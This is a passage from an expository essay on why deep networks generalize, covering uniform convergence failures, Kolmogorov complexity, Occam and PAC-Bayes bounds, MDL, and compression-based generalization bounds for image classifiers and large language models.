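Averages can also hide failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 of these measures and found that each had at least one experimental setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50 on small pictures of clothing. Switching the optimiser lowered the path norm from about 100,000 to about 0.1, and making the step size ten times smaller then raised it again, while the test error barely changed. They also prove that,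 in networks whose output doesn't depend on the overall scale of the weights, two training schedules can produce the same function at every step with weights of very different sizes. A measure of weight size can therefore grow by orders of magnitude while the network's predictions stay the same. One bound they tested did follow the difficulty of the data. It uses P(S), the chance that random weights fit the training set, and doesn't depend on the trained weights.

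These comparisons mostly address what Mingard and colleagues call the second-order question of why one trained network generalises better than another. A measure could do poorly on them and still help explain why large networks generalise at all. But it's hard to see how a measure could be the explanation if it rises as the generalisation gap falls, or changes when the function the network computes doesn't.

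### More data, worse bounds

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how the bounds change with the number of training examples, n. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell in proportion to n to the power −0.43. But the weights moved further from their starting values as n grew, and the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n, so two prominent norm-based bounds rose at least as fast as n to the power 0.68. With ten times as much data, the error fell by a factor of 2.7 while the bounds grew nearly fivefold.

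This result came from training with one example per step, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches. But even the crude VC bound shrinks as data accumulates, whereas the refined bounds replaced its large constant with quantities that grow with the data.

Nagarajan and Kolter attribute the problem to uniform convergence itself and construct a simple example in which it provably fails. Each input has two parts. The first is a short list of numbers that determines the label y, which is +1 or −1. This list equals 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The second part contains D random numbers that are independent of the label, where D is much larger than n. Their squares add up to about 32.

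A linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step for each example. Its weights on the first part are then 2nu. Its weights on the second part are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. Now multiply the classifier's output by the true label, so that a positive result means a correct answer:

- On a new input, the first part contributes 4. The noise contributes almost nothing, because random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The total is about 4.
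- On a training input, the noise matches its own copy stored in the weights, which adds about 32. The total is about 36.
- On a training input with the signs of its noise reversed, the same match subtracts 32. The total is about −28.

The classifier therefore makes no mistakes on its training set and almost none on new data, but it misclassifies every example in the reversed copy of its training set.

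A uniform convergence bound may fail only on a set of datasets with total probability δ. The reversed copy is exactly as probable as the original, because reversing the noise doesn't change its probability. Nagarajan and Kolter show that, whichever datasets one excludes within this limit, some training set remains together with its reversed copy. The classifier learned from that training set has a true error of at most some tiny ε but an error of 100% on the copy, so any uniform convergence bound is at least 1 − ε.

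The class in this example is already as small as it can be. It contains only the classifiers that gradient descent returns on typical data, and each of them has a test error below ε. Excluding the bad functions that a network could compute but never learns therefore can't rescue the theory, because the class already excludes them.

They found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. The test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. Yet when the researchers moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of them. Its boundary bulges around each training point far enough to include the nearby part of the other sphere, but around new points it mostly runs between the spheres. They conjecture that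 large networks in general learn boundaries that are simple at a large scale but intricate at a small scale, which the two examples make plausible but don't establish.

The argument has limits. In the failing case, the measured error is high and the true error is low, which is the reverse of overfitting, so the argument might not apply to a bound that only limits how far true error exceeds measured error. Nagarajan and Kolter know of no easy way to make the standard tools one-directional. They also don't rule out that uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularisation. Setting the noise weights in the linear example to zero leaves a classifier with few weights, a small error and a good bound. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that other researchers have recovered uniform convergence results for large models, but only by analysing a substitute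 predictor like this one or by restricting the problem.

*PAC-Bayes bounds* limit the average error of functions drawn from a distribution, according to how far that distribution is from a prior fixed before seeing the data. To get a bound for a single network, one usually places a distribution around its weights and then converts the result. Nagarajan and Kolter analyse the two standard conversions. One adds terms for the difference in error between the network and its randomised versions. In the linear example, this gives a bound of at least about 0.22, even though the true error is close to zero. The other keeps the randomisation so small that its effect on the output stays within the margin, and its bound is close to 1. Their argument doesn't apply to PAC-Bayes bounds on the randomised network itself or to bounds on a compressed network, and some of those are not vacuous.

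### Why no formula is accurate everywhere

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, prove that no formula for generalization error, whether or not it is based on VC dimension, can be accurate in all cases if it uses only the hypothesis class, the training set and the learned function.

Suppose a class shatters a set of d points, and a learner returns a function that fits a training set containing n of them, with n no more than d/2. If the learner happened to favour the true function, the error is zero. If the labels of the other points are arbitrary, the no-free-lunch count puts the error at around (d − n)/(2d), or at least a quarter. The training set and the fitted function are the same in both cases, so the safest estimate of the error is halfway between the two values, which is wrong by at least one eighth in either case. Gastpar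 and colleagues show that estimation errors of this size are common across combinations of learner and target.

Knowing the training algorithm helps only up to a point. If an algorithm does well on a suitable family of targets, it fails on other targets that look the same on the training set. For one problem with 11 possible labels, any estimate is provably off by at least 45 percentage points more than 40% of the time.

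They conclude that a bound for large networks should state which data or which algorithms it is meant for. They also acknowledge that one may not care whether a bound is accurate in every case, since it's easy to calculate it for a particular network and see whether it is tight. That seems a strong reply, because a bound that explains why networks generalise on photographs needs to be tight for photographs but can be loose for arbitrary labels. The explanation then has to include something about photographs, though.

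### Was this ever a mystery?

Two other observations seemed to contradict the older theory. In *double descent*, test error falls as a model grows, rises as the model becomes just large enough to fit its training data exactly, then falls again as it grows further. VC dimension typically grows with the size of the model, so it can't account for the second fall. In *benign overfitting*, a model fits noisy training labels exactly and still predicts well. The gap between training and test error can be large here, because the training error is zero and the noise keeps the test error above it.

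Both effects occur in linear models, where the reason is easier to see. At the threshold, only one setting of the weights fits the data, and those weights may have to be huge to reproduce the noise. A larger model has many settings that fit, and Zhang and colleagues point out that SGD started from zero converges to the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Memorising can be harmless in the linear classifier of Nagarajan and Kolter because it stores each example's noise in directions nearly perpendicular to new inputs.

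Small weights are only part of the answer, though. Zhang and colleagues fitted handwritten digits exactly with a method that picks the solution with the smallest weights, as measured by their norm, and got a test error of 1.2%. When they preprocessed the images, the error fell to 0.6%, but the norm rose from 220 to 390.

Wilson replies that a soft bias already accounts for this. A high-degree polynomial with a mild penalty on its higher terms would also pass the random-label test, because it can fit noise exactly, and polynomials are not considered mysterious. The bounds that correspond to a soft bias give each function its own share of δ. The random-label argument does not rule them out, because they depend on the function found. The shares add up to at most 1 and there are 10^50,000 ways to label CIFAR-10's training images, so a function that fits a typical random labelling has a share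 of around 10^−50,000 or less. The error bound for such a function is above 100%, as it should be, but it may be much lower for a function that fits the true labels.

On a harsher reading of this history, the random-label experiment ended the attempt to explain generalisation by the size of the class, and Nagarajan and Kolter ended the attempt to repair that explanation with properties of the trained weights. On this reading, nobody has since found what both camps wanted, which is a small bound for the network SGD returns that changes with data and architecture as the real error does. Someone who already thought in terms of priors might answer that researchers were asking the wrong question, since a learner with a good prior can generalise even when the class is large.

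These positions are more compatible than they sound. Wilson is right that the theorems predate deep learning, but they hold however shares are assigned to functions, so they don't explain why a network has its particular preference. A soft preference doesn't escape Nagarajan and Kolter's example either, because their result also covers bounds that give each function a different value. In that example, one can prove a good bound for the classifier without its noise weights, then show separately that those weights rarely change how new inputs are classified. I think this explains why the original classifier generalises, although Nagarajan and Kolter consider the first step incomplete on its own.

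### Where the theory still works

The older theory still justifies the standard machine learning practice of testing on held-out data. If nobody used the test images to choose the network, Hoeffding's inequality applies without a union bound. With CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the measured error is within 1.4 percentage points of the true error with 95% confidence, however many weights the network has. Gastpar and colleagues stress that this measurement gives little insight into why the network generalises, whereas a good bound would predict that it would.

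The union bound is needed again when people use the test set to choose between networks. For a thousand networks fixed in advance, the margin of error rises only from 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points. This calculation doesn't cover cases where researchers use the results to design the next network, because the networks are then no longer fixed in advance.

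## What is Kolmogorov complexity, and how does a short description limit test error?

The random-label experiment does not rule out a bound that gives each function its own share of δ, with larger shares for functions with shorter descriptions. The most general definition of description length is Kolmogorov complexity.

### The shortest program

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on a fixed *universal machine*, a computer that can run any program. Three strings, each a million binary digits long, illustrate how much it can vary. The first is 01 repeated 500,000 times, which a short loop can print. The second is the beginning of π in binary. It looks patternless, but a short program can print it by evaluating a formula for π. The third records a million tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much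 shorter than the string itself can print it.

A string chosen at random almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are too few short programs. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. There is one program of zero bits, two of one bit, four of two bits and so on, so fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs are shorter than n − c bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 2ᶜ has a program more than c bits shorter than itself. For example, fewer than one in 1,024 has a program more than ten bits shorter, on any machine and for strings of any length.

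K(x) does depend on the machine, but only up to a point. For any two universal machines A and B there is a constant c such that

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c for every x.

This is true because we can write an interpreter for B's programs in A's language and put it in front of B's shortest program for x. The constant c is the interpreter's length, which doesn't depend on x. The same argument works with A and B swapped, so the two measures never differ by more than a constant, a result called the *invariance theorem*.

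The constant matters when the object is small. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* that it becomes negligible only as the data grow more complex. The earlier functions f(x) = x and the cubic g agree at 4, 8 and 11, and listing all 19 outputs of any such function takes only about 81 bits. We can build a universal machine that computes g if the first bit of the program is 0, and otherwise runs the remaining bits on an ordinary machine. On the new machine, g has a one-bit program and every other function's shortest program is at most one bit longer than on the ordinary machine, so g is simpler than f. K therefore cannot help us choose between f and g until we have fixed a machine.

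### Why nobody can compute K

No program can compute K(x) for every string x. Suppose one could. We could then write a second program that goes through all strings in order of length, computes K for each, and prints the first one whose K is above a million. The counting argument shows that such a string exists. The second program consists of the routine for K, a loop and the number one million, which takes 20 bits. If the program is 50,000 bits long, it prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. A longer routine for K doesn't avoid the contradiction, because we can raise the threshold above the program's length, and doubling the threshold adds only one bit to the program.

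Upper bounds on K are computable. One can run all short programs side by side and record the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This length can only fall, and it eventually reaches K(x), but in general nobody can tell when it has, because a shorter program that is still running might later print x. Shaw and colleagues use a version of K that counts only programs within a fixed limit on time and memory. This version is computable and falls towards K as the limit rises.

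Any compression program also gives an upper limit, because a compressed file together with the decompressor is a program for the original. *Lempel–Ziv* methods, which the zip format uses, look for repeats. One version cuts a string into pieces from left to right. Each piece is the shortest stretch that has not already occurred, where an earlier occurrence may overlap the piece itself. The number of pieces is then a rough measure of complexity:

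- 0101010101010101 becomes 0 | 1 | 01010101010101, which is three pieces. The third keeps repeating what stood two places earlier, so it runs to the end of the string.
- 0110001011101010 becomes 0 | 1 | 10 | 001 | 0111 | 01010, which is six pieces.

With a million digits, the alternating string still has three pieces, while a typical record of coin tosses has roughly 50,000. As far as anyone knows, the digits of π repeat no more often than random digits would, so they should also have about 50,000 pieces, even though their K is small. A low count therefore shows that a string is simple, but a string with a high count may also be simple if its pattern is one the method can't detect.

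The complexity K(h) of a function h is the length of the shortest program that takes an input and returns h's output. When there are few possible inputs, one can estimate K(h) by listing the outputs and compressing that string, as Mingard and colleagues do for yes-or-no functions on 128 inputs. For an image classifier the string would be impossibly long, so a practical upper limit is the length of the code for the architecture plus the compressed weights. This limit can be far too high, because many weight settings compute the same function. If the small Inception network, once trained, computed only whether the top left pixel is bright, K(h) would be tiny, even though the network's 1.65 million weights take up 53 million bits.

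### From bits to errors

The bound also requires that the sum of 2^(−K(h)) over all computable functions h be at most 1. This holds because the standard definition of K only allows *self-delimiting* programs, meaning that no program is the beginning of another, so the machine can tell where each one ends. If the machine reads coin tosses instead of a program, the chance that they spell out the shortest program for h is 2^(−K(h)). Two different programs can't both come up, since neither is the beginning of the other, so these chances add up to at most 1.

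We can therefore give each function the share δ × 2^(−K(h)) and spend no more than δ in total. For a single function, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance that true error exceeds training error by t or more at exp(−2nt²) at most. Setting this equal to the function's share and solving for t gives the *Occam bound*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every computable function h satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

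With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 0.08 for a function with a 1,000-bit description and 0.26 for one with a 10,000-bit description. If the function makes no mistakes on the training data, a sharper bound replaces the square root with (K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n, which is about 0.014 and 0.14 for the same two lengths.

The bound covers every computable function at once, and the formula doesn't depend on the size of that class. The class has infinite VC dimension and is not PAC learnable, so the number of examples needed has to depend on the target. A function with a 1,000-bit description needs about 70,000 examples for an error of 1%, and one with a longer description needs more. *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, calls this weaker guarantee *nonuniform learnability*. Its drawback is that nobody knows beforehand how many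 examples will be enough, because the complexity of the target is unknown.

With 50,000 examples, the added term stays below 1 only for functions with descriptions shorter than about 144,000 bits, and below 0.5 only for those under about 36,000. A function that fits 50,000 random labels from ten classes almost certainly needs about 166,000 bits or more, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee for it. At 32 bits each, the small Inception network's weights take up 366 times the 144,000-bit limit, and only experiments can show whether real networks compress far enough to fall below it. A short description ensures a small gap between training and test error, but the gap can also be small when the description is long. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, for example, takes many bits to write down but makes almost no errors on new data.

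### Descriptions that leave digits out

A single function can be an expensive thing to describe when many similar ones would do equally well. PAC-Bayes bounds exploit this. Let P be a prior over functions, fixed before anyone sees the data, and let Q be any other distribution, which may depend on the data. The distance between them is

KL(Q‖P) = the sum over h of Q(h) ln(Q(h)/P(h)).

In one standard form, the bound says that with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

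average true error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)),

where both averages are over functions drawn from Q. If P(h) = 2^(−K(h)) and Q puts all its probability on a single function, then KL(Q‖P) is K(h) ln 2, and we are back at the Occam bound apart from a small logarithmic term.

Suppose instead that Q is the posterior from the first section. Then Q(h)/P(h) = 1/P(S) for every function h that fits the training set, where P(S) is the probability that random weights fit it, so KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(S)). If one in 2^1,000 random settings of the weights fits the data, the bound is about as good as for a 1,000-bit function, even if each fitting function would take far more bits to specify.

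*Minimum description length* (MDL) uses the same currency for a different purpose. Shaw and colleagues explain it with a sender and a receiver who both have the inputs X, while only the sender has the labels Y. The sender first transmits a model h and then whatever the receiver needs to correct its predictions. The total is

L(h) − log₂ p(Y | X, h),

where L(h) is the number of bits for the model and the second term is the number of bits for the labels, given the model's probabilities. MDL says to choose the model that makes the total smallest.

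Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels. Model A takes 50 bits to describe and gets 2% of the labels wrong, while model B takes 400 bits and gets none wrong. With a code designed for a 2% error rate, correcting A's mistakes takes another 141 bits, so A's total is 191 bits and MDL selects A. With 10,000 labels and the same error rates, A's total rises to 1,464 bits and MDL selects B, whose total is still 400. The switch comes at about 2,500 labels. Minimising the square-root version of the Occam bound would select A until there were about 140,000 labels. The two rules can therefore rank models very differently, although both penalise description length. MDL selects the model that best compresses the labels at hand, whereas the bound has to hold in the worst case, and the square root makes it very loose for functions with few training errors.

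The result also depends on the code for the models. Shaw and colleagues call a two-part code *universal* if no other two-part code gives a description shorter by more than a constant, whatever the data. Such codes exist, and their shortest total length equals the minimum of K(f) − log₂ p(Y | X, f) over all computable models f, up to a constant. No algorithm can find that minimum in general, because K is uncomputable. Shaw and colleagues prove that *transformers*, the networks behind most language models, have a family of codes that approaches this ideal as the networks grow. In their construction, some of a transformer's inputs hold a program and its weights act as the interpreter.

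In their experiment on an algorithmic task, the researchers built a simple solution by hand that generalised well, and it got a good score on a workable version of this objective. Standard training from random weights did not produce any such solution. A good measure of complexity is therefore of limited use to a learner that can't find the simple functions.

### Early attempts on networks

*Chaitin-Kolmogorov Complexity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld, 1990) applied these ideas to the randomness in neural network training. A nearest-neighbour program, which labels a new input by looking up the most similar examples, adds no randomness, so anyone with the program and the same training set can rebuild exactly the same classifier. A network starts from random weights, and traces of those random numbers remain in the function it computes. Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld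 argued that this raises the function's complexity and harms generalisation. They proposed training several copies of a network independently and averaging the outputs, which they concluded almost always lowers the expected complexity. Their simulations confirmed the effect. Several networks take more bits to store than one, but their average can still be simpler, because the average over all possible starting points has a short description, given the data, and the average of many copies comes close to it.

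Hinton and van Camp (1993) turned MDL into a training method. They added random noise to the weights and let training adjust the amount of noise on each one. A weight that tolerates a lot of noise needs few digits, so it can be described in few bits. They measured the description length of the weights by KL(Q‖P) from the PAC-Bayes bound, with Q the distribution of the noisy weights. Schmidhuber (1997) searched directly for short programs that print a network's weights, trying short and fast programs first. On toy problems whose correct weights followed a simple pattern, this search found networks that generalised from very few examples. However, the number of programs doubles with every extra bit, so this kind of search is practical only for very short programs.

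### Any code would do

The Occam bound doesn't by itself justify *Occam's razor*, the principle that one should prefer simpler hypotheses. Its proof uses only the facts that the shares 2^(−K(h)) add up to at most 1 and don't depend on the data. Every self-delimiting code has both properties if the user chooses it before seeing the training set, even a code that gives the shortest descriptions to functions nobody would call simple. *Understanding Machine Learning* introduces the rule of minimising this bound as a formal justification of the razor, but Sterkenburg (2025), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, notes that the textbook immediately corrects itself and concludes that there is "no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses".

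In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), Shalizi numbers all classification rules in some order and considers only those whose number is m to the power mᵐ for a prime m no larger than n, the number of examples. Most of these numbers are enormous, so the rules are very long programs. But for n = 1,000 there are only 168 of them. The chance that any of these rules with an error rate of 1% or more fits all 1,000 examples is at most 168 × 0.99^1,000, or about 0.7%. This bound depends on the number of rules, not the length of their programs. Simple rules are useful in the usual proof only because there are few of them.

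Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, makes a similar case against the best-known argument of this kind, which Blumer and colleagues published in 1987. They proved that a class is learnable if it has an *Occam algorithm*, one that quickly finds a reasonably short hypothesis that fits the data. Herrmann proves a very similar theorem about an algorithm that considers only the most complex hypotheses. By the same reasoning, that theorem would justify an "Anti-Occam's Razor". According to Herrmann, both theorems show that we can learn when the list of candidates grows slowly enough and is sure to contain something close to the truth. He thinks the argument depends mainly on this second condition, which is left unstated.

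Ming Li, who co-wrote the standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, replied to this criticism in a mailing-list thread started by Leuenberger (2024), *Occam's razor justification, missing page number*. He said that if an argument favours only a few "complex" hypotheses, their Kolmogorov complexity must be low after all. This is right about Shalizi's primes, since "rule number m to the power mᵐ" is a short description of a long program. It is less convincing for a list drawn at random. One could pick 168 of the yes-or-no functions on 128 inputs at random before seeing any data. Nearly all of them would have a K of about 128 bits or more on an ordinary machine, yet the bound would count only log₂ 168, or 7.4 bits, for each, which is enough to identify a function only for someone who already has the list.

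In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) reply that Herrmann's account leaves out part of the definition of an Occam algorithm. If the target has a description of ℓ bits, an Occam algorithm given m examples must return a hypothesis of at most ℓᶜmᵅ bits, for constants c ≥ 1 and α below 1. Since α is below 1, the permitted length grows more slowly than the number of examples, so the error bound shrinks to zero as m grows. Since ℓᶜmᵅ is never less than ℓ, the target is always on the list of candidates, so Occam algorithms don't need the extra assumption.

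The anti-Occam algorithm does need it. Keinath-Esmail and Louis first object that there may be no most complex hypothesis, because descriptions can be arbitrarily long. Even if there is one, a short list of the most complex hypotheses might not include the target. If we know only that the target's description has at least ℓ bits, we have to keep every function with a description at least that long to be sure of including the target, and that is nearly all functions. For yes-or-no functions of 20 binary inputs, we would then need 73 million examples by the formula to guarantee an error of 1%, though there are only about a million possible inputs. For a target known to have a description of at most 1,000 bits, we would need about 70,000.

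Shalizi thinks the first objection is unfair, since anti-Occam algorithms are well defined once someone fixes a representation, and Occam algorithms depend on the representation too. The second objection is stronger, but it doesn't make shortness special either. Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept that any other whole-number measure with a natural minimum could play the same role. With any such measure, one can start at the minimum and work upwards until the target is on the list, and description length is a convenient choice.

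They also agree with Herrmann that Occam algorithms don't justify believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. They cite Judea Pearl, who wrote in 1978 that "no logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility". Herrmann had complained that the theorem shows only that Occam algorithms imply learnability, when the converse would be more interesting. Board and Pitt had proved a partial converse in 1990, for classes in which one can attach a list of exceptions to any function and stay within the class. Their method runs the learner on the sample, then appends the few examples it still gets wrong. Their result let the length of the hypothesis depend on δ, a limitation that Keinath-Esmail removed in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (2023). So for many classes, being able to learn efficiently is equivalent to being able to compress the labels. Keinath-Esmail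 and Louis take this only as a practical reason to use Occam algorithms.

Sterkenburg offers a better defence of having some preference, which he calls *luckiness*. Suppose a learner sees 64 random examples of a yes-or-no function on 128 inputs. If every function takes 128 bits to describe, the error bound for a perfect fit is above 100% and useless. One extra bit can mark whether a full table or a shorter code follows. Functions without a short code then take 129 bits, and their bound is still useless. But if the function that fits has a 20-bit code, its error is at most 26%. The learner can therefore gain a lot and lose almost nothing. This justifies giving short codes to some functions but doesn't determine which ones.

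On that question, K has an advantage over other codes. A function's K is at most the length of its description in any computable code, plus the length of a program that decodes that code. A user of K therefore gets nearly the benefit of every computable code without having to guess which will suit the data. The drawback is the added length of the decoding program. If that were a few thousand bits, it would far exceed the 81 bits at stake for f and g on 19 inputs. For a photograph classifier with 50,000 examples, where the bound is informative up to 144,000 bits, it would use only a small part of that allowance.

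## How far can real networks and their data be compressed?

The Occam bound reduces part of the puzzle to measuring how few bits can describe a network that still fits its data. Storing each weight in 32 bits takes far too many for the bound to be useful. Researchers therefore restrict the weights during training or round them afterwards, then count the remaining bits and put that number into the bound. The resulting limit applies to the compressed network, so they also have to measure that network's training error.

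### A bound for handwritten digits

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, computed what they believed were the first non-vacuous generalization bounds for modern networks with more weights than training examples. They trained plain ReLU networks on 55,000 images to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. One network, with a single hidden layer of 600 units and about 471,000 weights, got 1.8% of the test images wrong.

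They used a PAC-Bayes bound instead of counting bits directly. The prior P was a normal distribution centred on the network's random starting weights. Q was another normal distribution, with its own centre and width for each weight. They started with Q centred on the weights SGD had found, then ran gradient descent on the bound itself. Like Hinton and van Camp's method, this adds noise mainly to the weights that tolerate it.

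For the 600-unit network, KL(Q‖P) was 5,144, equivalent to a description of about 7,400 bits, or one bit for every 63 weights. The noisy network misclassified 2.8% of the training images. The square-root formula would limit its true error to about 24%, and the sharper version that Dziugaite and Roy used gives 16.1%. The network's measured test error was 3.4%. Across six networks, the largest with 2.4 million weights, the bounds ranged from 16% to 22%, while test errors were about 3%.

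The same method gave a vacuous bound for a network trained on random labels, as it should. KL(Q‖P) for that network was about 290,000 bits, although 55,000 bits are enough to write out the labels themselves, so KL(Q‖P) can be far larger than the length of the shortest description.

The bound applies to a network that draws new weights from Q for every prediction, not to the one that SGD returned. It does show that the SGD solution lies in a large region of weights that fit nearly as well. Dziugaite and Roy left open why SGD ends up in such a region.

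### Compressing a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. The Occam bound is hard to apply here because the loss has no upper limit, since a model can assign the right token a probability close to zero, and because neighbouring tokens aren't independent.

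Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, bounded the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a uniform guess over the vocabulary. With about 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary and a 10% weight on the uniform guess, the loss on any token is at most about 19 bits. They treated each whole document as one example because they could draw documents independently.

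The researchers also needed extreme compression. They trained networks with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but adjusted only a short list of numbers, w, during training. Multiplying w by a fixed random matrix gives a longer list, which supplies the entries for pairs of thin matrices. The product of each pair is the change to one of the network's large matrices. With thin matrices of width four, 8,000 numbers determine the change to a million weights. The starting weights and the random matrix are generated from a random seed, so they take almost no bits to describe. After training, the researchers rounded the numbers in w to a few levels and used a code that gives the most common levels the fewest bits. They call the method SubLoRA.

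For a compressed network of 124 million weights, the bound was 12.12 bits per token, only 1.6 bits above the measured loss of 10.53 on held-out text. But the network predicts very poorly, since uniform guessing would give a loss of 15.62 bits and a normally trained network of the same size had a measured loss of 4.35. The normally trained network's bound was 70.76 bits, which is useless. It gives the right token a typical probability of about 1 in 20, whereas the compressed one gives it about 1 in 1,500 and often produces ungrammatical text.

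The bound does depend on the data. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the bound on how often the model's top guess is wrong became vacuous. Their bounds for four larger networks, with up to 849 million weights, were between 11.95 and 12.10 bits. They take this to disprove the claim that larger models are merely better at regurgitating their training text. The differences between these values seem too small and irregular to support that conclusion, though the larger networks were tuned less and might have done better with more tuning.

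### Counting tokens instead of documents

The generalization bound shrinks as the number of examples grows, and a corpus contains far more tokens than documents. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) found a way to count each token as an example, even though tokens in the same document depend on one another.

For a fixed model, the proof takes the average loss at each token under the true distribution given the earlier text, then subtracts the model's actual loss. Given the earlier text, this difference is zero on average, however strongly the token depends on its context. The differences therefore form a *martingale difference sequence*, like the winnings from a series of fair bets whose stakes may depend on earlier results. *Azuma's inequality* bounds their sum in nearly the same way that Hoeffding's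 inequality bounds a sum of independent terms. The rest of the proof is the same as for the Occam bound.

With billions of examples, the researchers could drop SubLoRA and round the weights of existing models instead. For Meta's LLaMA2 models, they used public versions with 2 bits per weight.

| Network | Weights | Tokens in the data | Bound, bits per token | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
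| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 9 billion | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 9 billion | 8.50 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 9 billion | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7 billion | 1.2 trillion | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 13 billion | 1.2 trillion | 4.52 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 70 billion | 1.2 trillion | 6.14 | 14.97 |

(A summary table in the paper gives 6.39 for LLaMA2-70B, but the error rates beside it are those of the chat version.)

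These models write fluent text, so the bounds no longer depend on degrading the network. To check whether a bound of 7.6 bits could reflect word frequencies alone, Lotfi and colleagues computed bounds for tables that predict the next token from the last few. The best bound was 10.5 bits, for a table that uses only the previous token. A table that uses the last four had a bound of 22.4 bits because it takes so many bits to store.

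However, the bounds rank the models badly. In both families the larger models have looser bounds, even though the larger LLaMA models have lower training loss. On a fixed amount of data, the bound's penalty term grows with the square root of the description length, so it is about three times as large for 70 billion weights as for 7 billion. Rounding LLaMA2-70B's weights to 4 bits each instead of 2 raises its bound further, to 7.33.

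The bound also limits only the loss when the next token is redrawn after a passage from the training text, not the loss on passages the model has never seen. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the next token is usually so uncertain that memorising the one in the training text would not help much. They estimated the bounded loss for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks. However, they compared only four models, all of which improve with size, so a high correlation was likely anyway.

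### When the data grow with the model

In practice, developers usually train larger models on more text. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, consider models with about 20 training tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. Let C be the description length per training token, measured in *nats* (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens and b the number of bits per weight, then, apart from a negligible term,

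C = (N/D) × b × ln 2.

With high probability, the rounded and smoothed model satisfies

expected loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + rounding cost,

where the expected loss again refers to redrawn tokens. V is the size of the vocabulary and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The training loss is that of the original model, and the rounding cost is the increase in training loss caused by storing each weight in b bits. The earlier token bound multiplied the largest possible loss by a term of order √C. Here the main term is C ln V, which is smaller because C is well below 1.

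Finzi and colleagues give a typical case with a vocabulary of 50,000 and 3 bits per weight, for which C is about 1/9. The term C ln V contributes about 1.2 nats, the smoothing term √(2C) about 0.5, and the other two together little more than 0.1. These terms add about 1.8 nats to a training loss of around 2, so the bound on the loss for redrawn tokens is about 3.8 nats. This is far from vacuous, since uniform guessing gives a loss of about 11, but it is nearly double the training loss.

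They evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data, at 4 bits per weight. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion weights, because rounding degraded it too much. Both the bound and the measured loss improved with model size. The improvement on the training loss came from Σ and the rounding term, which together account for a fraction of a nat. The two largest terms don't change when the numbers of bits per weight and tokens per weight are fixed.

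A non-vacuous bound is less surprising here than it would be for an image classifier with 33 weights for every training photograph, which is a much harder case. At 4 bits per weight, the model can store only 0.2 bits per training token, while even a good model needs about 3 bits to encode a token. The model therefore has too little storage to overfit severely.

### Coding the data while learning

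All these calculations describe the model first, as the sender does in the MDL example. With *prequential coding*, the sender can transmit the data without sending the model's weights. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks and the same random seed. The sender encodes the first token using the untrained network's probabilities. The receiver decodes it, and both train on it in exactly the same way, so their networks stay identical and they can use them to code the second token. They repeat this until the receiver has all the data and the trained network.

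A simpler learner shows how the code lengths add up. Suppose that after n yes-or-no answers, it predicts that the next will be yes with probability (number of yeses + 1)/(n + 2). If the first ten answers are all yes, it gives them probabilities 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 10/11. Their product is 1/11, so encoding the ten answers takes log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, instead of 10. The earliest answers take the most bits because the learner has had the least data to learn from. For a network, the total code length is the area under the curve of its loss on each new token, plus a small constant.

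Finzi and colleagues use the prequential code to estimate how much information a network takes from its data. This code encodes the data and the trained network together. Someone who already had the trained network could encode the data at its final loss. The difference between the two code lengths is the area between the loss curve and its final level, a calculation that doesn't include the number of weights. This difference is roughly an upper limit on K(h). The limit isn't strict, because the network's final loss might not give the shortest encoding of the data.

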